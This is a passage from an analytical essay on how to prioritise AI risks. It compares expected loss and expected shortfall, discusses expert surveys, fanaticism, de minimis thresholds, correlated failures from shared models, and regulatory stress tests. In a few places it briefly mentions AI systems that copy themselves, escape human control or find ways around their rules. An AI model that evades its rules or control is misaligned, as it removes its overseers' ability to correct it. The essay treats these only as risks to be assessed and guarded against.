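The price assigned to a catastrophe is the weakest assumption in these calculations. Raising or lowering it equally for both risks doesn't change their order. Dangerous capabilities have the larger expected loss under any distribution that fits the published figures, provided that every severe event costs at most $10 billion and all catastrophes cost the same amount, at least $100 billion each.

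But the two risks may lead to catastrophes of different sizes. False information overtakes dangerous capabilities if its average catastrophe costs more than about 1.7 times as much. The table ignores losses below the catastrophic level, which are comparatively small:

| Average catastrophe, dangerous capabilities | Average catastrophe, false information | Expected losses, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
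| $100 billion | $100 billion | $21.5 billion and $12.8 billion |
| $10 trillion | $10 trillion | $2.15 trillion and $1.28 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $2 trillion | $215 billion and $256 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $2.15 trillion and $12.8 billion |

A factor of 1.7 is small compared with the range of level 5, which runs from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion, or from a million deaths to about eight billion. The experts gave every risk on the list between a 5% and a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, so none is more than about four times as likely as another to cause one. If one risk's average catastrophe is five times as bad as another's, the first risk has the larger expected loss whatever probabilities the experts gave the two, again ignoring smaller losses.

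This is even clearer when the risks are measured by expected deaths. Suppose 1% of the catastrophes from dangerous capabilities kill everyone and the rest kill a million people each, while every catastrophe from false information kills a million. Expected deaths are then about 17 million from dangerous capabilities and 128,000 from false information, a ratio of 136 instead of 1.7. Almost all of the difference comes from the 1%, which the experts could not express on the scale.

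A distribution within level 5 also lets ES differ between the two risks. Suppose the cost of a catastrophe follows a Pareto distribution that starts at $100 billion. A tail index of 2 gives an average catastrophe of $200 billion, and the heavier tail of 1.5 gives $300 billion. In billions of dollars, the results are:

| Tail index, dangerous capabilities | Tail index, false information | Expected losses | 90% ES |
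|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 43 and 26 | 293 and 226 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 65 and 26 | 500 and 226 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 43 and 38 | 293 and 354 |

In the last row, dangerous capabilities rank first by expected loss and false information ranks first by ES. Catastrophes from dangerous capabilities are more common, but losses in the worst tenth of outcomes are larger for false information because its tail is heavier. The experts' answers don't show which row is right. Someone who thinks self-copying AI systems are the most likely route to extinction would choose the second row, where both measures agree.

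### Prices, gaps and baselines

The scale also treats different kinds of harm as equal. A loss of $100 billion, around a thousandth of the world's yearly output, and a million deaths both count as catastrophes. American regulators have typically valued preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million per death, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. An event that kills 500,000 people would be equivalent to a loss of $5 trillion, but the scale rates it only as severe.

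If severe events often involve deaths on that scale, $1 billion is far too low a value for them. If the average severe event were as bad as the average catastrophe, expected loss would depend on the chance that either occurs, which is between 28% and 76% for dangerous capabilities and between 31% and 77% for false information. Because these ranges overlap, the published figures would no longer determine which risk ranks first.

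Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with political harm. They put authoritarian lock-in (a dictatorship that nobody can remove) at the same level as a million deaths, but suggest it may be closer to a hundred million.

The financial bands leave out losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The threshold for a catastrophe was originally $10 billion, but testers thought this too low because some risks already cause more than that in a year. The researchers raised it to $100 billion without extending the severe band to match. An expert who gives a $50 billion loss a 10% probability must therefore count that 10% as either severe or catastrophic. The choice changes the expert's mean severity by 0.1, which is twice the gap between dangerous capabilities and false information, and changes the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points. The researchers warn that small changes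 to the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line.

Experts also had to decide which losses to count. One asked whether the harm from a biased system meant all of its harm or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. The example was a statistical formula for kidney function that overestimates the health of some patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients couldn't afford. Vasco Grilo raised the same problem in a comment on the online announcement of the results (Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*). He wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of harm and not only AI. If they would change little, the experts may be blaming AI for risks that already existed.

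This matters more for some risks than others. Fraud and inequality existed long before AI, so an expert who counts every loss in which AI plays a part can reach $100 billion over five years much sooner than one who counts only the increase due to AI. There are no earlier losses of this kind for an AI system that escapes human control. Counting all losses would therefore raise familiar harms relative to new ones, even in a ranking by probability of catastrophe.

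### What worries the experts most

The researchers also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks that most concerned them over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralization at 23.5%. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting them in a medical emergency, came eighth but ranked 20th by mean severity.

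This difference has several possible explanations. Experts could choose any of the 24 risks as a concern, but they rated severity only for risks they knew about. They may also care about harms that the severity scale measures badly, such as weaker friendships. Some evidently gave priority to harms already happening. One expert chose biased decisions, scams and misinformation for that reason, adding that none depends on "speculative breakthroughs". This is close to ranking by likelihood, although the expert also expected all three to get worse.

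The ranking of concerns doesn't consistently follow likelihood, since dangerous capabilities are in its top five too. But using this ranking to set priorities would move overreliance up 12 places without any change in its estimated harm.

### Forecasts with a higher bar

Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 much lower, between 0.01% and 0.35%, while the Delphi panel put it at 21.5% from dangerous capabilities alone. But the tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity, while the panel's threshold was one million deaths or $100 billion.

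The different definitions could account for the whole gap. If all the catastrophes the panel had in mind kill more than a million people, and the number of deaths follows a power law, then a 21.5% chance of at least a million deaths and a 0.35% chance of at least 800 million imply a tail index of about 0.6. With the tournaments' lowest figure, 0.01%, the index is about 1.15. Both are within or close to the range researchers have found for pandemics, cyberattacks and earthquakes, so the two sets of forecasts may be compatible.

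This is only a consistency check. Many of the panel's catastrophes might kill nobody, in which case its probability of a million deaths is lower than 21.5%. Some real disagreement probably also remains, since specialists tend to give higher probabilities of disaster than trained forecasters, as they did for extinction. Saeri and colleagues found their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose match that would allow a forecast as low as 2% for a panel estimate of 20%.

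The tournament figures matter for the ranking because they provide information that level 5 leaves out. If deaths can't exceed eight billion, an index of 0.6 means that the average catastrophe kills about 80 million people, while an index of 1.15 means about 6 million. These averages differ by a factor of 13, although both fit the panel's estimate of 21.5%. The panel's probabilities of catastrophe for dangerous capabilities and false information differ by a factor of only 1.7.

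## How much weight an unlikely catastrophe should get

People who agree about the probability and size of every AI risk can still disagree about which one to tackle first. One person may want to prevent a small harm that is certain to happen, while another wants to prevent a huge harm that is extremely unlikely. More data can't settle this disagreement, and any choice of risk measure favors one side of it.

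### The confidence level as a value judgement

Expected shortfall (ES) moves from expected harm toward the maximum loss as the confidence level rises, so choosing the level means deciding how many times over a death in a rare catastrophe counts. Suppose one AI system is certain to kill 1,000 people next year, and another has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million:

| Confidence level | ES of the certain harm, in deaths | ES of the unlikely catastrophe, in deaths |
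|---|---|---|
| 0% (expected harm) | 1,000 | 100 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 99.99% or higher | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The certain harm ranks first until the level reaches 90%, after which the catastrophe does. No evidence about the two systems could show which row is right. An assessor who uses 99% would accept almost 10,000 certain deaths to remove a risk that kills 100 people on average. That may be reasonable, but the assessor needs to justify it.

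Bank regulators had an easier choice because they could pick a level roughly as cautious as the old VaR, whereas for AI there is no earlier level to match.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has a more general theory, risk-weighted expected utility, which Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call the best-defended alternative to the standard account of attitudes to risk. Like ES, it weights outcomes by their rank from best to worst. Buchak separates how bad an outcome is from how much a person dislikes risk, and represents the dislike by a risk function r, which rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. For a one-off harm L with probability p, her formula reduces to:

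weighted harm = [1 − r(1 − p)] × L

Here 1 − p is the chance of avoiding the harm. If r(q) = q, the weighted harm equals the expected harm. If r(q) = q², which describes someone averse to risk, a 0.5% chance counts as almost 1%. Risk B, the 0.5% chance of losing $100 billion, then has a weighted harm of about $1 billion, twice its expected harm.

ES fits the same formula with a risk function r that stays at zero until q reaches the confidence level, then rises in a straight line to one. The flat stretch is why ES ignores harm outside the tail, but Buchak's formal theory requires r to rise everywhere. Her theory does allow a mixture of ES and expected harm, because its risk function has no flat stretch.

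Buchak leaves the choice of risk function to the individual. That seems right for someone betting their own savings, but it is harder to accept when a company releases an AI model and the people it might harm don't share the company's attitude to risk.

### Tiny chances of vast harm

Ranking risks by expected harm leads to what philosophers call "fanaticism", a willingness to give up any certain good for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough one. This is a strange consequence for a measure that may look neutral because it counts each possible death in proportion to its probability. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates it with two charities. One will certainly save one life. The other has a 1% chance of saving 1,000, or ten lives on average, so someone who maximizes expected value gives to that one. The same person would also give up the certain life for a 1 in 10^26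 chance of saving 10^27 people, because that is ten lives on average too.

Fanaticism needs stakes that can grow without limit. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, a one-in-a-billion chance of human extinction amounts to eight expected deaths, and it won't outrank many other AI risks. The expected loss is far larger if preventing future lives also counts. According to a forum *Summary* of another of Kosonen's papers, about 140,000 trillion people will live in the future if humanity lasts a billion years with a steady population of 11 billion. On that estimate, the same one-in-a-billion chance amounts to an expected loss of about 140 million lives, and it ranks above an event that is certain to kill 100 million people.

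### Ignoring small probabilities

*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton 2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The argument draws partly on the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The average prize is infinite, so someone who maximizes expected value should pay any price to play, and will very probably end up poor. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the same remedy in a 1714 letter.

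VaR ignores one-off losses whose probability falls below a threshold. A defender of VaR could claim some philosophical support for this, but the thresholds that philosophers suggest are much lower. Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, chose one in 10,000, about the chance that a 56-year-old dies on a given day. That is a hundredth of the 1% threshold implicit in a 99% VaR. Monton uses roughly one in 2 quadrillion and regards the threshold as partly a personal matter.

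Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* defends treating tiny probabilities as zero on the grounds that the evidence may be too weak to support them. This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about extinction forecasts. But evidence that can't distinguish one in a million from zero may not distinguish one in a million from one in 10,000 either, so it isn't clear why an assessor should round down instead of up.

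Whether a risk passes a cut-off also depends on how the assessor groups outcomes. With a threshold of one in 10,000, extinction from a pandemic this century might count, while extinction from a pandemic that starts on a particular day would not. An assessor can divide any extinction scenario until each piece falls below the threshold. The same would happen to a list of AI risks if an assessor split "cyberattack" into 500 kinds of cyberattack.

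Beckstead and Thomas repair this with "tail discounting". An assessor ranks all outcomes from best to worst, compares the averages of those outside the extreme tails, and uses the tails only to break ties. Dividing an outcome into pieces no longer matters, because the pieces stay in the same part of the ranking. For a list of harms, this is nearly the reverse of ES, which averages the tail and sets aside the rest.

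Tail discounting still has a sharp cutoff. With a threshold of one in a million, it implies that a 0.99-in-a-million chance of everyone dying is preferable to a 1.01-in-a-million chance of one person dying. Beckstead and Thomas find such a view untenable. A 99% VaR has the same kind of cutoff at 1%, where people are more likely to encounter it.

Whether tail discounting ignores extinction can also depend on what the assessor is ranking. If the outcomes are numbers of deaths this decade, extinction is the worst of them, and a low enough probability puts it in the discarded tail. Kosonen ranks whole futures by their value, including futures full of suffering that she thinks would be worse than extinction. If those futures are likely enough, extinction falls in the middle of the ranking and tail discounting keeps it.

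Small risks that are each ignored can also add up to a large one. Suppose towns ignore any chemical whose chance of killing a resident is below one in 10,000, and a new chemical has a one-in-20,000 chance of killing someone in each of 100,000 towns. Every town ignores it, yet if the risks are independent, the chance that somebody dies is more than 99%. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, use cases like this to pose a dilemma. ("De minimis" is the legal term for something too small to bother with.) If each local decision-maker applies the cut-off separately, together they can ignore a practically certain death. If someone applies it to the whole population over time, they must predict all the later decisions that will add to the risk, which nobody can do. A regulator who wanted to ignore small risks from AI models would have to forecast every model that companies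 will release.

The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests that drivers consider the risk of a fatal crash across all their trips. The chance of dying on a single trip is tiny, but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, so always wearing a seat belt makes sense as a policy. This reasoning works well because a driver's trips are so alike. Successive AI models are less alike, so ten safe releases are weak evidence that the eleventh will be safe if it can do something new.

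The philosopher Martin Smith would set the threshold for ignoring a risk by how abnormal the event is, not how improbable. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, reject this too, mainly because it keeps a threshold. It would also be hard to say what counts as normal for a new technology. UBS thought a collapse in AAA-rated securities would be abnormal, so Smith's test could have led it to ignore that risk.

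### Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every rule for weighing unlikely outcomes has a serious drawback. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten for a trivial increase in risk, so each looks worth making. After 50,000 trades, the chance that the ticket works is less than one in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

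The same paradox arises with harms. Multiply the deaths in a disaster by ten while making it 0.1% less likely, and it seems worse. Repeat this often enough, and a certain disaster turns into one that will almost certainly never happen. Anyone who compares such risks must accept at least one of these:

- Recklessness: however great a certain harm is, and however tiny a probability, some larger harm at that probability is worse.
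- Timidity: in some cases, a slight reduction in the probability of a harm makes up for any increase in its size.
- Non-transitivity: one risk can be worse than a second, and the second worse than a third, without the first being worse than the third.

VaR is timid, because a loss whose probability falls just below 1% stops counting, however large it is. Expected harm, Buchak's theory and ES are all reckless unless there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. For small probabilities, a 99% ES gives a loss a hundred times as much weight as expected harm does. So when regulators replaced VaR with ES, they moved from timidity to recklessness. This hardly matters to a bank, whose losses can't go far beyond the point at which it fails, but it could matter a great deal to someone who makes the same change when prioritizing AI risks and counts harm to future generations.

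The natural way to avoid this problem is to say that there is a limit to how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas doubt this, since another year of suffering doesn't seem less bad because many came before it. A limit also makes present choices depend on distant events. If enough terrible things have already happened in remote galaxies, the universe is close to the limit, and preventing a disaster on Earth has almost no value.

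Recklessness holds that any finite harm can be outweighed by a larger one, however unlikely the larger one is. This view is also uncomfortable because, under weak assumptions, it implies that any chance of an infinite harm outweighs every finite harm. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that someone who accepts recklessness should in practice do little except look for small differences in the probability of infinite value. The usual reply is that such possibilities cancel out, but Barrett finds it suspiciously convenient that they would cancel in every case.

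### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Some philosophers accept fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson derives it from principles that sound much less controversial, and Kosonen gives a simplified version of his argument, shown here with small numbers. A safe grant certainly saves one life. A risky grant has a 1% chance of saving 101 lives and otherwise saves nobody. Some number of people will also live on a distant planet that the donor can't affect. That number is zero in the 1% of cases where the risky grant succeeds. In the other 99%, it is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, so each of those numbers has a probability of 0.99%.

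| | Risky grant would succeed (1%) | Risky grant would fail (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lives on the distant planet | 0 | 1 to 100 |
| Total with the safe grant | 1 | 2 to 101 |
| Total with the risky grant | 101 | 1 to 100 |

Both grants give every total from 2 to 100 the same probability, but the risky grant has a 1% chance of reaching 101, against 0.99% for the safe one, and a correspondingly smaller chance of ending at 1. The risky grant seems clearly better, because it is at least as likely to reach any given total and more likely to reach some. If events on a planet that nobody can affect shouldn't alter the choice, the risky grant is also better without the planet. Adding more cases and more lives extends the argument to chances as far below 1% as one likes, which leads to fanaticism.

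Kosonen points out that the two principles behind this argument conflict when a gamble has infinitely many outcomes. A weaker version of the second principle, which applies only when the distant events are independent of the donor's choice, avoids the conflict. The weaker version doesn't cover the example above, where both depend on the same chance event, but it does cover a more complicated case of Wilkinson's. Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) thinks the intuition against fanaticism can't be satisfied in every case.

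### When the expected loss has no limit

Economists ran into a practical form of this problem with climate change. In 2009 Martin Weitzman showed that the expected loss from warming can be unbounded even though nobody can lose more than everything they have. Suppose the welfare loss doubles each time people's consumption halves, because it brings them closer to starvation, and each halving is half as likely as the one before. Then every halving adds the same amount to the expected loss, as every toss does in the St. Petersburg game, and the total grows without limit.

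The heavy tail in Weitzman's argument comes largely from ignorance. Even if the effect of greenhouse gases on temperature follows a bell curve, scientists have to estimate the curve's width from limited evidence. Allowing for uncertainty about the width gives their forecast a heavier tail, like that of a Student's t distribution. Evidence about AI catastrophes is scarcer, so the same reasoning would apply more strongly.

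William Nordhaus replied that the result holds only in special cases, where the tail is heavy enough and welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In the example, the total is finite if each halving is a third as likely as the one before, instead of half as likely, or if there is a limit to how bad extinction can be. Nordhaus added that people don't act as though they would pay any price to remove a tiny chance of extinction.

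His reply removes the infinity, but the expected loss still depends on the limit someone chooses. Two assessors can agree about all the science and still recommend very different spending if one sets the badness of extinction at a million times a year's output and the other sets it at a billion times.

Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the evidence plausibly supports a distribution over the value of the long-term future whose average is undefined, because enormous gains and enormous losses are both too likely for the average to converge. Expected value theory would then never rate any option above another. A list that contains only harms can't have an undefined average, though its average can still be infinite.

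### Probability neglect

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has written about "probability neglect", the opposite mistake from ranking by likelihood, in which people react to how frightening an outcome is and barely notice how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which probability had much less effect on what people would pay to avoid pain than on what they would pay to avoid losing money. The typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid losing $20, participants would pay $1 at 1% and $18 at 99%.

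AI catastrophes are easy to picture after decades of films about them, so assessors who stop ranking risks by likelihood could give these catastrophes too much weight. The detailed disaster stories that Carpenter and colleagues propose might make this worse, which is another reason to have separate people judge the probabilities.

A tail measure does not protect against this error. The 99% expected shortfall of a one-off loss is the same whether its probability is 1% or 99%, and maximum loss ignores probability altogether. Even the participants who feared the shock paid a little more to avoid it when it was nearly certain.

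### Small changes in the risk from AI

Much of the argument about tiny probabilities barely applies to the total risk from AI. Published estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 run from 0.01% to more than 20%, partly because their definitions of catastrophe differ. Monton's cut-off would exclude none of these estimates, and even Buffon's would exclude at most the lowest. A person also doesn't have to be a fanatic to care about a 5% chance of a million deaths, which is 50,000 deaths on average.

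A single policy's effect on the probability of a catastrophe can be much smaller than the probability itself. A calculation in the *Summary* of Kosonen's paper assumes that the chance of extinction from AI in the next hundred years is 0.1%, and that $1 billion of safety work would lower this by one hundredth of its value, or one in 100,000. Someone who applied Buffon's threshold to changes in probability would ignore the entire billion-dollar programme. A donor who gives $10,000 of that money changes the probability by only one in 10 billion.

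Kosonen answers that people should consider what they can achieve together. An asteroid that many weak defences could jointly stop will hit if every operator stays home because one defence hardly matters. A reader commenting on the *Summary* objected that a person who cares only about results has no reason to consider a collective probability, since nobody controls what the others do. The objection is weaker for a government, which can fund the whole programme or set one rule for every company.

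Ordinary expected value can handle the donor's choice without a cut-off and without counting future generations. If a $10,000 donation reduces the chance of extinction by one in 10 billion, it saves an average of 0.8 lives among the eight billion people now alive. Spent on malaria nets, the same money saves about 2.5 lives, according to the *Summary*, so the nets are the better choice. But if the chance of extinction is 1% instead of 0.1%, and AI safety work still removes a hundredth of it, the donation saves eight lives and AI safety is the better choice. The answer depends on the disputed chance of extinction and on the guess that $1 billion of work would reduce it by a hundredth.

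ES can show no benefit from such work. Suppose an accident would kill a million people, and a policy lowers its chance from 10% to 9%. Expected harm falls by 10,000 deaths, and Buchak's weighted harm, with r(q) = q², falls by about 18,000. The 99% ES stays at one million deaths and would fall only if the chance dropped below 1%.

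## Turning a ranking into decisions

A government with money for one project can't simply choose the risk at the top of a ranking of AI risks, even if everyone accepts the ranking and the measure and estimates behind it. Some risks do most of their damage in combination with others, and the worst risk may be the most expensive to reduce.

### Risks that strike together

Suppose there are ten equally likely futures. Risks X and Y each cause a loss of 100 in the tenth future and nothing in the others. Risk Z causes a loss of 120, only in the ninth. The worst 10% of outcomes is a single future, so the 90% expected shortfall (ES) is 120 for Z and 100 each for X and Y, which ranks Z first. But X and Y occur in the same future, so the total loss in the worst future is 200, none of it from Z.

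| Risks removed | Loss in ninth future | Loss in tenth future | 90% ES of the total | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 200 | 200 | 32 |
| Z | 0 | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| X | 120 | 100 | 120 | 22 |
| X and Y | 120 | 0 | 120 | 12 |
| X and Z | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Removing X lowers the total ES from 200 to 120, while removing Z leaves it at 200. If there is money for a second project after X is removed, the assessor should remove Z instead of Y, because the ninth future is now the worst.

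Value-at-risk (VaR) is more misleading here. The 90% VaR of the total is 120, and removing Z reduces it to zero, although one future in ten still has a loss of 200. Expected harm also favors removing Z, because it adds up the three risks and ignores whether they coincide. Ignoring that is reasonable if two losses of 100 are no worse together than apart, but it is a mistake if a country could recover from one such loss but not from two at once.

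The Euler principle is banks' standard way to divide a portfolio's risk among its parts. It measures how much the total changes when one part grows or shrinks slightly. For ES, as *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models* (2014) shows, a part's contribution is its average loss in the outcomes that form the tail of the total. That gives 100 for X, 100 for Y and zero for Z. *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (2007) adds that these contributions are fairly easy to estimate for ES, but not for VaR. The contributions describe only the effect of small changes. Removing X completely lowers the total by 80 instead of 100, because the ninth future then becomes the worst.

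*A tale of two allocations* (2026) compares this contribution with a risk's expected share of the loss in the tail. The two can differ widely. Suppose the tail consists of two equally likely outcomes. In one, fraud causes the whole loss of $1 billion. In the other, fraud costs $1 billion and a cyberattack costs $9 billion. Fraud contributes $1 billion to an ES of $5.5 billion, or 18%. But its average share of the loss is 55%, because it causes all of one loss and a tenth of the other. Like ranking by likelihood, average share ignores the size of each disaster.

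AI risks may coincide because many organizations rely on the same model. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study a group of AI agents built on one foundation model, a large model that many products share. They prove that sharing the model keeps the group's expected shortfall from falling below a certain level, however many agents join.

Suppose 100 banks use AI agents to make payments, and each has a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs it $10 million. The total expected loss is $10 million a year, whether or not the failures are connected. If they are independent, the 99% expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst 1% of years) is about $44 million, because usually only four or five banks fail in those years. If all the banks use one model and it fails everywhere at once, the 99% expected shortfall is $1 billion. A ranking that lists each bank's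 risk separately would look the same in both cases.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit shared dependence in advance, since monitoring cannot remove the floor. Their parameters are illustrative, so they don't show how high the floor is for any real group of agents. The expert estimates from the Delphi study don't show this either, because the experts judged each of the 24 risks separately. Touzet and colleagues recommend estimating connections between risks with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. But someone has to decide which events lead to which, and Touzet and colleagues concede that it is difficult to check whether those links are right.

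### Martin and Pindyck's three catastrophes

Working down a priority list can be a mistake even if the risks are independent. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) consider a society that can pay to eliminate several kinds of catastrophe. They measure the benefit of eliminating one as the largest share of consumption the society would give up forever to do so, and the cost as the share it would actually have to give up.

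In one of their examples, the first catastrophe costs a third of consumption to avert and is worth half. The second and third each cost a fifth and are worth three-eighths. All three pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and the first seems the most urgent. To find the best combination, Martin and Pindyck convert the figures into changes in welfare. With the degree of risk aversion they use here, a benefit of w becomes B = 1/(1 − w) − 1, and a cost of τ becomes K = 1/(1 − τ) − 1. Society should choose the set of catastrophes with the highest score:

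score = (1 + the sum of B over the set) / (the product of (1 + K) over the set)

| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| First | 1.33 |
| Second | 1.28 |
| First and second | 1.39 |
| Second and third | 1.41 |
| All three | 1.37 |

The best choice is to avert the second and third but not the first, even though someone who could avert only one should choose the first. This is because benefits add while costs multiply. Averting the second and third takes 36% of consumption. Averting the first as well would take a third of what is left, from people who by then can spare it less easily.

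Martin and Pindyck also applied their model to seven real dangers, using rough figures. With moderate risk aversion, society should avert five of them, including a major epidemic and nuclear terrorism, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With higher risk aversion, it should avert the climate catastrophe but no longer bioterrorism or storms. They call the numbers speculative, but the change comes from a general feature of the model. The climate catastrophe is rare and very large, so its importance grows fastest as people become more averse to large losses.

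Most AI safety work costs too little for this to matter. A $1 billion program costs about one hundred-thousandth of the world's yearly output, and Martin and Pindyck accept the ordinary cost-benefit test for a few projects of that size. A long pause in AI development might cost several percent of output, so a government would have to weigh it together with its other large projects. Many small projects together can have the same effect as one large one. If a society is already paying to prevent many small catastrophes, preventing a large one has to offer at least as much benefit for its cost. This argument for addressing common harms holds even when the probability of catastrophe is not in doubt.

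Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, finds a similar conflict when projects have uncertain but correlated effects. Funding projects from the top of a priority list until the money runs out is then inconsistent with choosing the set of projects that reduces risk the most.

### The best buy

An assessor can take account of both dependence and cost by comparing possible actions instead of risks, and measuring each by its effect on the total:

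value of an action = (measured risk of the total without it − measured risk with it) / cost

This method compares actions one at a time. When actions are very large or their effects interact, the assessor has to compare whole sets of actions, because the best set may leave out the best single action.

Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 0.5% chance of killing a million people next year, and an attack on power grids has a 0.2% chance of killing 200,000. Assume the two never happen together. The pandemic ranks first by likelihood, expected harm and expected shortfall. A $1 billion program would lower the pandemic's probability to 0.49%, while a $100 million program would halve the probability of the grid attack to 0.1%.

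| | Pandemic | Grid attack |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 5,000 | 400 |
| 99% ES, in deaths | 500,000 | 40,000 |
| Cost of the program | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Fall in total 99% ES | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Fall per $100 million | 1,000 | 20,000 |

The program against grid attacks is 20 times as cost-effective as the pandemic program, although the pandemic is more than 12 times as bad. An assessor can test this conclusion the same way as the probabilities. The grid program remains more cost-effective unless it works less than a twentieth as well as expected. Such tests are important for AI because estimates of how much a safety program would help are mostly guesses.

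In this example, expected harm gives the same answer, because the two disasters together have a probability of only 0.7% and fit within the worst 1% of outcomes. If the pandemic had a 1% chance, it would fill that tail by itself. The grid program would then not reduce the total ES, even though it would still save 200 lives on average. An assessor who uses a tail measure to choose between actions should therefore also calculate the fall in expected harm.

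Ranking actions also counts the full benefit of a measure that reduces several risks. Better protection against the theft of AI models could make both biological attacks and cyberattacks less likely, but it might not be the best response to either. Martin and Pindyck handle such cases by treating the catastrophes that one policy would prevent as a single catastrophe.

### Risks that nobody can estimate

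An assessor who can't estimate a risk may leave it out, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero. The Basel rules forbid this for risk factors that a bank can't model, and make the bank hold capital against a stress scenario instead. AI assessors could adopt a similar rule and write a severe scenario for each danger they can't estimate, work out the harm, and use a cautious default probability until someone produces evidence for a lower one.

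With a default probability of 1% a year, a scenario that kills 100,000 people enters the ranking at 1,000 expected deaths a year. If a developer's tests later justify a probability of 0.1% a year, the figure falls to 100. The rule therefore gives the developer a reason to run those tests, which it would have a reason to avoid if unknown risks counted as zero.

The bank rule needs two changes to work for AI. First, a bank without an acceptable scenario must assume the maximum loss. For many AI risks the maximum is the death of everyone, so they would all tie for first place. Second, a bank holds a limited number of positions, but people can imagine any number of disasters. Two hundred scenarios, each with a 1% annual probability, would imply two catastrophes a year on average. It would be better to set one probability for all the unestimated catastrophes together and divide it among the scenarios,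 so that adding another doesn't raise the total.

For the gravest dangers, a regulator could require proof that a system withstands a specified failure, without estimating how likely that failure is. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied combine such fixed requirements with estimates of probability. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of takeoff, however unlikely that is. A nuclear plant must survive a set list of accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe, even if a safety system fails at the same time. Its engineers also estimate the probability of thousands of other sequences of events, a practice that became more common after a chain of equipment failures and human errors caused the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The US Navy's program for keeping submarines watertight goes furthest, rejecting probability estimates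 for certification because nobody can verify them.

Touzet and colleagues argue that some AI harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove it. This is a stricter standard than the other industries meet. The engine rule guarantees only that the aircraft can climb after one particular failure, not that it will never crash. Touzet and colleagues themselves explain that developers of current AI can't give even this weaker kind of guarantee, because nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do, models sometimes find ways around their rules, and nobody can safely test a real loss of control. They therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems.

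Until then, a regulator can set fixed limits on the model's surroundings, which engineers understand better than the model itself. For example, it could require that the model have no access to a power grid's controls. Nagaraj and Lee give a reason to prefer such limits to monitoring when the damage is permanent. In their model, no amount of detection can replace prevention, because they assume that a reviewer can't stop an irreversible action in time. That assumption is more plausible for an agent that acts in milliseconds than for one that must wait for a human signature.

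Banks also use reverse stress tests, which start with an unacceptable loss and work back to the events that could cause it. At UBS, such a test might have started with a loss of $20 billion. The bank held about $50 billion of super senior securities, so it could have worked out, without any price history, that a 40% fall in their value would be enough. The test would not have shown how likely that fall was, and executives who rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic might have rejected this one too. But they would have had to explain why it couldn't happen, which would have required looking at the underlying loans.

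Engineers use a similar method called fault tree analysis, which Touzet and colleagues adapt to AI. Suppose the unacceptable outcome is that a terrorist releases a pathogen designed with an AI model's help. The terrorist must either trick the model into helping or steal a copy of it, and must also obtain the DNA and succeed in the laboratory. Training the model to refuse such requests blocks only the first of these two routes, while stricter checks on DNA orders block both. An assessor can see this without estimating any probabilities.

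If the assessor does assign probabilities to the steps, multiplying them as though the steps were independent is risky. Two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would both fail only once in 10,000 attempts if their failures were unrelated. If half of each safeguard's failures come from a shared flaw, both fail about once in 200 attempts, or 50 times as often.

### Losses beyond a developer's assets

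A developer's own ranking of risks can differ from society's even if both use the same estimates. A company can't pay out more than it owns, and its shareholders normally lose no more than the value of their shares. If the company has assets of W and causes harm of L, the most it can lose is:

developer's loss = the smaller of L and W

Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion. One of its models has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and another has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion.

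| | 2% chance of $10 billion | 0.1% chance of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to society | $200 million | $10 billion |
| Expected loss to the developer | $200 million | $50 million |
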